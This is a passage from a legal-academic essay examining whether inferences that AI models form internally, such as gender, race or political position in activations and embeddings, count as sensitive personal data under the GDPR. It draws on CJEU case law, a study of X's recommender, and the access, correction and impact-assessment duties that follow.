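Courts have divided such operations into steps in different ways. The Court of Justice treated the whole certificate check as processing, without ruling on whether scanning, displaying and assessing would each have counted alone. The Bundesverfassungsgericht separated recording a number plate from checking it. In *Bridges*, the High Court examined the passers-by's facial templates separately, although the police were looking for other people.

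In those systems, an engineer can point to the stage that performs each step, but a chatbot has no separate stage that computes gender. In the toy example, the gender score depends on all three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), and the same three numbers could also represent ballet and the request for advice. The operator could not leave out the gender calculation and keep the rest. It could remove the gender direction while the model runs, but that would add a step.

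It is therefore more natural to read an inference that nobody extracts or stores as part of a single set of operations, whose purpose is to answer Anna. She could still complain that these operations treated her unfairly. The inference becomes a separate operation once the operator does something further with it, such as running a gender probe on her activations or exporting an embedding to a program that ranks advertisements. Neither is part of answering her request for career advice, so the operator would need another purpose.

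If every unstated inference were instead a separate operation, the operator would need a purpose for inferring Anna's gender, and it may never have had one. In the čTečka case, the ministry knew what its app was checking. When the case returned to the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, the judges still found the ministry's decree unlawful, partly because the decree did not explicitly define the purpose of the processing, according to *Data Protection in the Context of Healthcare* (2025).

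## When does an unstated inference count as sensitive data?

Anna's operator wasn't trying to infer her gender or race. That doesn't exclude the calculation from the definition of processing, but it might matter under Article 9 of the GDPR. A company can process ordinary personal data on one of several legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. To process data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin or political opinions, it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2), and for most commercial services the realistic one is explicit consent. An operator that never meant to infer anyone's race is unlikely to have asked for consent to do so.

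The CJEU has interpreted Article 9 in several judgments since 2022. None of them concerned numbers inside an AI model.

### A spouse's name

A Lithuanian law against conflicts of interest required the heads of bodies that received public funds to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. The Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online. Readers could often tell from the partner's name, which is not sensitive in itself, whether the official lived with a man or a woman. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU had to decide whether publishing the name counted as processing data about sexual orientation.

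Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs and trade union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life and sexual orientation. The Advocate General observed that data can reveal something indirectly, whereas "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The Court nevertheless treated both groups alike, because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would have weakened the protection Article 9 is meant to give. Data are therefore sensitive if someone can work out the protected trait through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

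The argument is easier for race and politics than it was for sexual orientation. Article 9 covers data "revealing" race or political opinions, so even the narrower reading would have covered deductions about them.

Anna's operator could still distinguish the case, because the Commission put the names on a public website, where anyone could draw the conclusion, while nobody reads Anna's activations. The operator might argue that an inference nobody sees reveals nothing. The next two judgments weaken that argument, because neither depended on publication.

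### Neither aim nor accuracy

Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, through cookies and embedded features such as the "Like" button. It linked these data to their accounts and used them for personalised advertising, among other purposes. Some of the sites dealt with sensitive subjects. For example, a visit to a political party's website may hint at the visitor's political opinions.

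Germany's competition authority took action against the practice in 2019. According to a summary by datenrecht.ch, the authority thought that merely opening a website devoted to an Article 9 subject produced sensitive data. Advocate General Rantos instead asked whether the data allowed profiling of the user by sensitive category. In his view, an objective risk of such profiling was enough, even if the company did not intend it.

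In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU likewise considered what the data could reveal. It left the German court to determine whether the data, alone or combined with the Facebook accounts, "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed. If they do, the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company is trying to obtain it.

An operator therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that a representation of race is a by-product of training, or that it is wrong. If Anna took her husband's surname and the model represents her as belonging to his ethnic group, the error doesn't make the data less sensitive. The trait can also be someone else's, since the Court included information about "any other natural person". That would cover a guess about the origin of Tomás Ferreira, the colleague Anna mentioned.

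The Court also said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Activations mix ballet, the request for advice and possibly race in the same numbers, so if courts applied this rule to AI, a single readable representation of race might bring the entire calculation under Article 9. But the Court was considering browsing data, in which each visit is a distinct item, and it isn't obvious what would count as an item in a vector.

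### A certain degree of probability

The third case began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. One had been selling pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon since 2017. The other sued under unfair competition law because customers had to enter their names, addresses and order details without giving explicit consent to the use of health data. The German Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether this information counted as health data, since someone who orders hay fever tablets may be buying them for a relative.

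According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a commentary by the law firm Härting, Advocate General Szpunar wanted courts to consider the content of the data and all the circumstances of the processing. He also wanted them to require a degree of certainty before treating the data as sensitive. Fratini and Lo Tauro (2024) explained that under his approach, an order would not have counted as health data if it supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions.

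In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU (2024) did not adopt this limit. It held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer. It refused to distinguish between types of medicine, and it repeated that neither the accuracy of the information nor the controller's aim matters.

Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, called the link between the medicine and the customer's health weak and warned that the Court's approach may deter companies excessively. This objection is stronger for AI, because a pharmacist can see that a medicine relates to health, while an operator cannot tell what a model has encoded by looking at its activations.

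In July 2026 the Court held that information about doping violations is not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). Four Austrian athletes had brought the case over the online publication of doping sanctions, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reported. So a link to medicine does not always make information sensitive. The ruling gives Anna's operator some room to argue that a weak clue reveals nothing, but it does not bring back a requirement of intention.

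### What remains of the older view

Around the time the GDPR took effect, Wachter relied on a 2012 case about the European Parliament to read Article 9 as covering indirect clues only if the company intended to infer the sensitive trait and the data were a reliable basis for doing so. Wachter criticised both conditions. Someone a company misclassifies and then treats worse suffers the same harm as someone it classifies correctly, and a postcode can stand in for race whether or not anyone intends it to. Later judgments have changed these conditions.

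The 2023 judgment is incompatible with the first condition. Older articles that still cite intention as a requirement no longer describe the law.

Reliability is harder to dismiss, because it can mean either that the conclusion is true of the particular person or that the data provide a reasonable basis for it. The Court has ruled that the conclusion need not be true. It has not ruled that data reveal a trait when they provide no reasonable basis for any conclusion about it. If a probe finds "Portuguese" in activations no more often for people with Portuguese surnames than for everyone else, those activations hardly "allow" information about origin to be revealed. *Lindenapotheke* requires only "a certain degree of probability", which the Court did not quantify.

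Meta knew which sites people had visited and the pharmacist knew what customers had ordered, even if neither cared about the conclusions. Anna's operator, by contrast, may not know that its model represents race at all, and the Court has not ruled on such a case. But the Court's reasoning depends on what the data make possible and on the risk to the person, and the operator's ignorance changes neither. That ignorance is more likely to affect the size of a fine than how the data are classified.

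The operator might also object that the deduction is too difficult. Anyone can draw a conclusion from a spouse's name, but reading race from activations requires a trained probe. In *Breyer*, the Court excluded ways of identifying people that take disproportionate effort. It has not set a similar limit for "revealing", though a national court might adopt one. Such a limit would not help this operator much, because it has the model's weights and could train a probe with modest effort.

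### Political positions inside X's recommender

The best evidence from a service in use concerns political opinions, which Article 9 protects. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied "Who to follow", the feature that suggests accounts on X, formerly Twitter. X represents each user with an embedding of 256 numbers. It had published the system's general design but not the numbers, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from outside.

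They recruited volunteers in France to install a browser plug-in that recorded the suggestions X showed them. Between January 2023 and May 2024, it captured 2,549,008 suggestions shown to 682 people. The researchers kept the 26,338 accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers. Adding the volunteers, some of whom were already among those accounts, gave them 26,509 users to study.

In the published design, the user, the candidate account and the type of link each have a vector. The system adds the first and last of these, multiplies the result by the candidate's vector, number by number, and sums the products:

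score = (user + link type) · candidate

Candidates with high scores are more likely to appear as suggestions. The researchers adjusted the users' positions until the pairs that X had suggested scored high and other pairs scored low. They also fitted the positions to data on who followed whom, because the two sources together predicted the links in their data better than either alone.

The reconstruction had an AUC of 0.70 on suggestions held back for testing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three simple rules, including one that suggested the friends of friends with the most followers, did worse than chance.

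For the users' politics, the researchers relied on an existing dataset that places people on a left–right scale according to which members of the French parliament they follow. Political scientists' ratings of the parties anchor the scale. It covered 8,249 of the users. Software estimated age and gender from names, photographs and profile texts. For each attribute, the researchers then searched the 256-dimensional space for the direction that correlated with it most strongly:

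| Attribute | Correlation with the best direction |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
| Hostility to elites | 0.863 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity of the account | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

A correlation of 0.887 means users' positions along one direction account for about 79% of the variation in their left–right scores. Fitting 256 numbers to random data for 8,249 people would produce a correlation of about 0.18, so chance cannot explain the result. Age and gender do not explain it either, since positions along the political direction correlated only weakly with positions along the age (0.172) and gender (−0.275) directions.

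The reconstructed embedding is much more informative about politics, which Article 9 covers, than about gender, which it does not. The software's errors in inferring gender may explain part of the difference.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The researchers did not see X's own numbers. An AUC of 0.70 is well above chance but leaves many suggestions unexplained. X's system also uses signals that the reconstruction lacked, such as likes and reposts, and it filters and rearranges the suggestions after scoring them. The plug-in recorded only what appeared in desktop browsers, and the volunteers who answered a survey tended to be left-leaning men over 35. When the researchers rebuilt the embedding using only male, only older or only left-leaning volunteers, it matched the original less closely than in their other tests.

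A more serious problem is that both sides of the main comparison use the same kind of data. The political scores come from whom people follow, and so does part of the reconstruction. Some of the 0.887 may therefore reflect this overlap and not anything specific to X. The researchers answer that X's system also learns from whom people follow, so if this information is enough to produce a political direction in a reconstruction, the full system can learn one too. This is a persuasive argument about what the system can learn, but it does not establish that the figure for X's own embedding would be 0.887.

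The political dataset also includes only people who follow at least three members of parliament. Their politics may be much easier to infer than those of someone who uses X to read about football.

A second experiment avoids the problem of reconstruction because the researchers trained their own recommender. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) used the posts that nearly 40,000 X users had shared. Through ordinary training on these posts, the recommender developed a left–right representation of the users that was independent of age and gender. This is not X's system, but the result supports the view that a political direction can emerge without anyone designing it.

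### Removing the political direction

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the political information made a difference to the suggestions. They removed it by projection, a calculation that deletes the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction. If *x* is a user's position and *w* is the political direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new position is:

x − (x · w)w

Suppose a user is at (2, 1) in a toy two-dimensional space where the political direction is (0.6, 0.8). The user's political score is (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. Subtracting the direction multiplied by this score leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a political score of (0.8 × 0.6) − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0. Doing this for every user, with each user's own score, gives them all a political score of 0 and keeps their other differences.

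One projection is rarely enough, because other directions may still carry some of the same information. The researchers therefore searched for a new political direction after each removal until they found no statistically significant correlation. They then generated 50 suggestions for each user with the original embedding and 50 with the altered one.

The new suggestions were more politically varied by 0.477 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual rule of thumb. The topics that the suggested accounts posted about hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.948 on a scale where 1 means identical. Removing left–right position changed the set of suggestions more than removing any other attribute the researchers tried.

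Like steering, the removal shows that the political direction influences the results, at least in the reconstructed system. It also matters for the rule about inseparable data, because an operator that can remove politics from an embedding will find it hard to argue that the sensitive part could not be separated.

The new suggestions cover similar topics, but that doesn't prove users would like them as much, and the researchers could not test this on X itself. Projection also removes only linearly encoded information, so a more complex model might recover users' politics from what remains.

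### Active and passive profiling

In their Tech Policy Press article *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) placed such systems on a scale from active to passive profiling. X's advertising system is at the active end. The campaign group AI Forensics reported in June 2025 that advertisers on X could use sensitive labels to exclude people, and that the energy company TotalEnergies had excluded users interested in Green politicians. Someone had to create those labels, and X could delete them.

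In X's Community Notes, users write fact-checking notes, and an algorithm publishes those that people with differing viewpoints find helpful. To do this, it has to estimate each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Nobody programmed the algorithm to use a left–right scale, but one emerged, and the system depends on it.

"Who to follow" is more passive. Its designers wanted good suggestions and, as far as outsiders know, did not ask for political profiles. Chatbots are at the passive end, since their guesses about users arise from patterns in the text they learned from. An operator can still push a chatbot towards active profiling. According to the article, the instructions for a "romance" persona of X's chatbot Grok included finding out the user's sexual orientation.

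Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see a dilemma for regulators. If passive profiling is exempt, a company can let a system learn its users' politics, locate the political direction with the same tools researchers use, and use it to target people while claiming it never profiled anyone. But covering passive profiling would make a vast number of ordinary AI systems illegal. They also argue that companies can no longer plead ignorance, because these tools let them find out what their systems have learned.

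If a company picks out a political direction in the embedding and uses it to choose an audience, a court could treat that new use as active profiling without condemning the recommender that produced the embedding. But the company could instead pass the whole embedding to a program that ranks advertisements and let that program learn which numbers predict clicks. If political advertisements do better with users at one end of the political direction, the program will exploit that, again without anyone having asked for it. An exemption for by-products would cover this program as well as the recommender.

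The number of systems that would break the law under a broad reading of "sensitive data" is a weak legal argument against that reading. In *Nowak*, the CJEU did not let inconvenient consequences determine what counts as personal data, and it has read Article 9 broadly despite similar warnings. Judges may still hesitate to adopt a reading that would put most recommender systems in breach at once.

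Bouchaud and Ramaciotti go further and conclude that every system on their scale violates the GDPR if regulators apply it consistently. This is too broad for chatbots. In their own example, the model treats a user who does ballet as a woman, but Article 9 does not list gender. They also do not show that all of these systems fall outside the exceptions. Their argument is strongest for X's recommender, where the trait is protected, the operator stores the embedding, and removing the trait from the reconstruction changes the results.

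Article 9 has an exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public", which X might invoke because others can see whom its users follow. The Court interprets that exception strictly, and in the Meta case it required a clear, deliberate choice to make the information accessible to everyone. A user who openly follows two politicians may have made that choice about those two follows, but hardly about a political position that X's system computed from the behaviour of thousands of other people.

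### Could any text be sensitive?

The most common objection to a broad reading is that it has no clear limit. Wachter, drawing on an earlier article by Tal Zarsky, accepted that everything is potentially sensitive data that "we just do not know" about yet. A request for recipes without pork may suggest a religion, a question about wheelchair access may suggest a disability, and a surname may suggest an ethnic origin. If data is sensitive whenever such an inference is possible, a staff directory contains sensitive data about ethnic origin, and almost every conversation with a chatbot needs explicit consent.

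Lawyers and scholars have suggested several ways of drawing a line. For activations that represent Anna's race, they lead to different results:

| Test | Data are sensitive only if | Position after the CJEU's rulings | Result for Anna's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The operator wants to learn the trait | Rejected in 2023 | Not sensitive |
| Use | The trait affects how the system treats the person | Not required so far | Sensitive if removing the direction changes the answer |
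| Reliability | The data support the conclusion well enough | Probability suffices, with no stated minimum | Depends on how well a probe predicts race |
| Context | The setting makes the conclusion a realistic one | Partly open | Weaker in a chat about careers than on a site about ancestry |

Counting an inference as sensitive data only if it is used would exclude the many traits that a probe could find but that make no difference to anyone, and steering offers a way to test for use. This approach fits the wording of Article 9 less well, because the prohibition covers all processing, including storage. A company that keeps a list of trade union members is processing sensitive data even if it never acts on the list. A court could still treat use as good evidence that the data reveal the trait, without requiring it.

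Reliability and context have more support in the case law. The requirement that data "actually allow" a conclusion must exclude some data, and the doping judgment confirms that not every suggestive fact counts. These tests also give more sensible results for the staff directory, because a surname alone is only a rough indication of origin and nothing about a directory prompts readers to infer it.

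Activations differ from the directory in a way that favours Anna, because if a model represents her race, the system has already made something like a deduction. In the Court's cases, somebody could have deduced sensitive information from a name, a website visit or an order, and the judges did not ask whether anybody had. A court worried that everything is potentially sensitive could draw the line between what someone might conclude from a text and what the operator's system has encoded. This would narrow Article 9 for ordinary documents while still covering many unstated inferences. No court has adopted this test, and it would reward operators for not looking inside their models.

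Lawmakers could narrow Article 9 itself. A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus from late 2025 reportedly limited it to data that reveal a trait directly. The Commission reportedly dropped this limit before publishing its proposal, which instead contained an exception for sensitive data left in AI systems. Under the leaked wording, Article 9 would probably not have covered the spouse's name in the Lithuanian case or most orders for hay fever tablets. The effect on activations is harder to predict. An operator would argue that activations reveal nothing directly if reading them requires a probe. Anna could answer that a direction representing race is a more direct sign of how the system classifies her than the surname that triggered it.

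### Anna's gender and Anna's surname

Gender is not on Article 9's list, so only the ordinary rules can apply to the model's guess that Anna is female, no matter how confident the guess is or how much it affects the model's advice.

A guess about gender can still help to reveal something that Article 9 protects. Suppose that a user who has not given a name writes, "My wife thinks I should give up ballet and retrain." The model represents the user as a woman because of the ballet. Combined with the word "wife", that representation suggests that the user is a lesbian. The user may well be a man, but after the Meta judgment the inference does not have to be correct. The combination only has to allow a conclusion about sexual orientation, as the partner's name did in the Lithuanian case.

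When Anna gives her surname and the model represents her race, it represents a trait listed in Article 9. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes could read race from surnames almost perfectly in one open model, so the requirement of probability would probably be met if Anna's chatbot behaves the same way. The data would not fall outside Article 9 just because the operator had no interest in her origin or the model got it wrong. The operator could better argue that the representation is not personal data, or that a surname in a chat about careers does not reveal anyone's origin.

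The second of these arguments can also help Anna. If her surname alone reveals her origin, her message is already sensitive data and she doesn't need to prove anything about activations. The representation matters most when no single detail in the text would reveal ethnicity, for instance when a model combines a turn of phrase, a festival and a favourite dish into a representation of it. An operator is also least likely to notice the inference in these cases, because searching its chat logs for sensitive words would find nothing. To detect it, the operator would have to train a probe for ethnicity and run it on its users' activations, and the results would themselves be data revealing ethnic origin.

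## What would an operator have to do if the GDPR applies?

The operator already has duties to Anna because it processes her message and account details. If the representation "female" is also personal data, those duties extend to a pattern of numbers that nobody at the company has decoded. The operator would need a lawful reason to compute the representation. It would also have to tell Anna about the representation, give her access to it and correct it if it is wrong. Most of these rules are designed for a controller that can read its own data.

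The controller is usually the business that offers Anna the chatbot, because it decides what the service is for. If that business is a careers website that rents its model from an AI company, the AI company is probably a processor, the GDPR's term for a body that handles data on a controller's behalf, unless it also uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training. The website has to answer Anna's requests about her data but receives only text, while the AI company has the activations. Article 28 requires the processor to help the controller respond, so the website would have to secure that help in its contract.

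### A lawful reason to infer gender

Article 6 lists six legal bases, and every use of personal data needs one. A chatbot operator would normally argue that the processing is necessary for its contract with the user or for its own legitimate interests.

In *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025), the CJEU applied this test of necessity to gender. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, which rejected the complaint. The Court held that a company can rely on a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to performing it. A railway can carry passengers without knowing their titles and can use a neutral greeting. Having carriages reserved for one gender on some night trains did not justify asking every customer.

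The company also could not rely on legitimate interests if it had not told customers which interest it was pursuing, or if it collected more data than was strictly necessary. Customers' rights could also outweigh that interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

Career advice doesn't depend on gender any more than a rail ticket does, so if inferring "female" is a separate operation, *Mousse* makes it hard to justify. But SNCF Connect could remove its compulsory field, and a chatbot has no such field to remove. If the whole calculation is a single set of operations, the operator can argue that it can't answer Anna without computing activations, whatever else they represent.

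The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted on 10 November, set out how to assess legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and real at the time. The processing must be necessary, and it isn't if less intrusive means would reasonably work just as well. The person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest. The company should carry out and document this assessment before it starts processing.

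For an unstated inference, much depends on whether an alternative would work "just as well". A railway loses nothing by using a neutral greeting, but removing a gender direction can disturb other things that a model represents. An operator has simpler options, such as not adding Anna's first name and hobbies to every prompt. If the advice is as good without them, the operator will struggle to show that it needed to include them.

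For the surname that triggers a representation of race, the operator would also need one of Article 9's exceptions.

### Limiting purposes and data

Under Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. If the operator uses Anna's conversation to answer her question, and later turns it into an embedding to choose her advertisements, it is using the data for a second purpose. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether the two purposes are compatible, including the link between them, the context and the consequences for the person. Someone who asks a chatbot for career advice may not expect the conversation to determine which job advertisements she sees.

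Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. An operator can't easily make a model compute fewer numbers about Anna, since the same numbers represent her question and perhaps her gender. But it can control what goes into the prompt and how long it keeps the results. Deleting the cache after a few minutes and not building an embedding would reduce the data it holds.

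A stricter reading would require the operator to check whether its model's activations contain gender and remove it if they do. Running a probe on every customer would create thousands of new gender labels, even though the check is meant to minimise personal data. The operator could instead test the model on invented messages, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did, and apply what it learned to the service without labelling any real user.

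### What rights attach to an inference?

Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, examined the GDPR's rights one by one to see which cover inferred data. They separated individual inferences, such as an estimated age, from the categories and profiles in which companies place people. Reading the articles mainly by their wording, they reached these results:

| Right | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
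|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous | Partly |
| Access (Article 15) | Partly | Partly |
| Correction (Article 16) | No | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Yes, in connection with an objection | Yes, in connection with an objection |
| Portability (Article 20) | Probably not | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes |

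All these rights apply to data that a company obtains from the person or from someone else. Custers and Vrabec objected that people therefore have the strongest rights over what they already know about themselves, and argued that the GDPR's aims support a broader reading.

They also thought practical difficulties were a weak excuse, because a company that can extract an inference to make a decision can also extract it for the person it describes. This argument is persuasive for an advertising profile with an entry for gender, but less so for activations, because a model can act on a representation of gender without anyone extracting a label.

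**Information.** Article 13 sets out what a company must tell people about data collected from them, and Article 14 does the same for data obtained elsewhere. An inference fits neither perfectly because the company produces it. Custers and Vrabec suggested treating it as data the company had obtained from itself, which would bring it under Article 14. They also cited Article 29 Working Party guidance that a company must disclose the categories of inferred data if creating such data is one of its purposes.

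That guidance, as worded, does not cover an operator that never intended to infer gender. Such an operator could still tell users that the model may represent characteristics they haven't mentioned and that this may affect its answers. The notice would be honest and easy to give, but Anna could not learn from it whether this had happened to her.

**Correction.** In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), Hungarian authorities had registered a transgender man, a refugee from Iran, as female. They refused to change the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The CJEU held that Article 16 required them to correct inaccurate data about gender identity. They could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery. It also held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an authority collected the data.

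The ruling helps the woman whose writing about Linux leads a model to represent her as a man. Custers and Vrabec had doubted that people could correct inferences, partly because nobody can verify a prediction such as a 75% chance of developing cancer within five years. But the woman knows her own gender. In Custers and Vrabec's own example, a man whom a company records as female has the entry corrected, which is hard to reconcile with the "No" in their table.

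The operator could reply that its model stores no statement that she is a man, only activations resembling those for messages by men. That resemblance may be accurate as a statistic. The purpose test is also hard to apply, because the operator had no purpose for its inference, unlike the Hungarian authorities, who kept the gender entry for one. If a court ordered a correction, the obvious remedy would be to save "the user is a woman" and add it to her prompts. The model would then have the right gender, but it might be more likely to give her stereotyped advice.

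Correction does nothing for Anna, because the model's guess about her is right. She objects to how the model used it.

**Erasure.** Anna can ask the operator to erase data that it no longer needs or that it processed unlawfully. Ordinary activations are usually gone by the time she asks. An embedding is easy to delete, but the system may recreate it at the next update. Custers and Vrabec described a similar problem, in which a municipality deletes an entry by hand and a nightly update from a central database restores it. To make erasure last, the operator would have to delete the saved memory "does ballet" and anything computed from it. If it had already shared an embedding, Article 19 would require it to tell the recipients about the erasure, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

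**Objection.** Under Article 21, Anna can object if the operator relies on legitimate interests, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She has no such right if the operator relies on the contract. Her right to object to direct marketing, including related profiling, is absolute, so an operator that uses an embedding to choose her advertisements would have to stop when she objects, even if no one can show that the embedding represents gender.

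In a chat, the operator would find it harder to comply with an objection to the gender inference alone, because steering the model towards "no information" generally failed in Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests. The operator could more easily stop using saved facts and give Anna a conversation without memory, but the model could still infer her gender from what she types next.

### One access request

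Suppose Anna asked for career advice on 1 June and sends the operator an access request on 10 June. She wants a copy of all her personal data and asks whether the model inferred her gender. The operator has one month to reply and can extend this by two months if the request is complex.

| Item | Does the operator have it on 10 June? | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, answers and account details | Yes | A copy |
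| Saved memory, "does ballet" | Yes | A copy |
| Activations and cache from 1 June | Almost certainly not | That it did not keep them |
| User embedding | Only if the service builds one | The numbers, their origin and their use |
| A label such as "female, 80%" | Only if someone has run a probe | The label |

If Anna asks for a copy of the activations, the operator's simplest answer is that it has none. Recital 64 supports this answer, since it states that a controller should not retain personal data solely to be able to respond to possible requests. Requiring the operator to log every activation in case she asked would also greatly increase the data it holds about her.

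An embedding is harder to deal with because it still exists. The CJEU held in *FF v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023) that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. In the toy example, the operator could send Anna a faithful copy of the three numbers (2, −1, 0.5), but she could not learn anything from them. The operator could also explain which behaviour the embedding summarises and which programs use it, but this would not tell her whether it represents gender.

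To answer her question about the conversation, the operator would have to do the following:

1. Recover the exact prompt, including its own hidden instructions and any saved facts it added.
2. Run the same version of the model on that prompt to recompute the activations.
3. Train a gender probe on other messages, or use an existing one, and check it against a text baseline.
4. Apply the probe to Anna's activations, which in the toy example gives "female" a probability of about 80%.
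5. Steer the model to see whether changing the representation changes the advice.

The last step goes beyond giving Anna a copy of her data, since it involves investigating what caused the model's answer. Without it, she would learn that the model probably represented her as female, but not whether this was why it suggested nursing.

Decoding would itself be new processing, because the operator would run a new calculation on Anna's personal data and produce a written label it did not have before. It would need a legal basis for this. If Article 15 required decoding, the operator could rely on its legal obligation, but that requirement is in dispute. Article 15 covers data that an operator is processing, and it is usually read as not requiring the operator to create more. Anna's consent could provide the legal basis instead. If she also wanted to know whether the model had represented her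 race, her consent would have to be explicit, because the result would be sensitive data.

The operator's position is weaker if it already uses a gender probe, for instance to test for bias or select advertisements. If it has applied the probe to Anna, the label is ordinary inferred data and she can ask for it. If it has not, a court might still decide that making her embedding intelligible would take little extra work. An operator that has never built a probe has the best excuse, so the access right gives companies some reason not to build one.

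The operator might also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, because enough disclosed inferences could help a competitor reconstruct its system. Custers and Vrabec quoted the Advocate General in the SCHUFA case, who accepted trade secrets as a legitimate concern but not as grounds for an absolute refusal. Disclosing that the model represented Anna as female would reveal very little about how it works.

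### Does Article 11 help the operator?

Under Article 11, a controller does not have to keep, acquire or process extra information solely to identify someone for GDPR compliance. If the controller can show that it cannot identify the person, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 do not apply unless the person supplies details that make identification possible.

Article 11 excuses a company from finding out who someone is, which hardly helps Anna's operator because it already knows whose account the conversation belongs to. The operator doesn't know what the activations represent, but using a gender probe to interpret them would not help it identify Anna. Article 11 doesn't address interpreting data about a person the company has already identified.

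The article is more useful to a service without accounts or persistent identifiers. If a visitor asked for her embedding, the company might be unable to tell which one was hers, though the text and time of her conversation might be enough to identify it. Custers and Vrabec saw a gap in the rules here, because a company that has removed names from its data for analysis does not have to restore them so that someone can exercise the right to erasure.

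### When does advice become a decision?

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws with suitable safeguards. Article 22 almost certainly doesn't cover the chatbot's suggestion that Anna should become a nurse, since she decides what to do with the advice. Many such suggestions could together influence thousands of people's careers, but Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals.

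Recital 71 gives recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit applications as examples of what Article 22 covers. If Anna applied for a job and software rejected her because a model had scored her application too low, Article 22 would very likely apply. It would apply equally to a chatbot that could approve or refuse loans, but not to one that only explained how mortgages work.

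*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023) extended Article 22 to companies that leave the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a credit score for a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory, and the bank might not have the information needed to explain the score.

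The same gap could arise with AI models. A lender might buy a repayment score from a company that computes it from customers' embeddings, a use similar to Alipay's risk assessments. If the lender nearly always follows the score, the scoring company makes the decision for the purposes of Article 22. The same would be true of a company that scores job applicants for an employer, but if the employer's staff read the applications and regularly depart from the scores, the scoring probably falls outside the article. The Court has not decided whether a company that supplies only the embeddings, leaving someone else to compute the score, could be making a decision.

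These conclusions hold whether or not the model represents gender. But if it represents race and the decision is based on that representation, Article 22(4) also applies. It generally prohibits automated decisions based on sensitive data without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not, because she could not understand it. If the company claimed trade secrets, it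 had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

An operator can produce such an explanation without decoding any activations. If Anna's job application mentioned ballet, the company could replace "ballet" with "boxing", run the model again and report how the score changed. This would show that the hobby affected the score, but not whether it did so through an inference about gender. The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", so Anna could argue that an explanation that leaves out gender is incomplete. To give her a complete explanation, the company would need a probe and a steering test.

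### Assessing the risks in advance

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Its examples include systematic and extensive evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, and large-scale processing of sensitive data. A scoring service for employers or lenders clearly needs one. A general chatbot with millions of users may need one too, especially if its activations represent users' race or politics.

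This duty suits unstated inferences better than the right of access does, because it applies before the system processes anyone's data and concerns the system as a whole. The operator can send the model invented job applications, probe its activations for gender and race, and test whether these inferences change the results. Ignorance of such inferences is also hardest to excuse under this duty, because its purpose is to find risks in advance.

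### What the pending reform would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added Article 88c to the GDPR, recognising a company's legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. EU governments explicitly opposed the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reported that the May draft had moved most of the article's content into the preamble. The governments' October negotiating position then restored the article as Article 88bis.

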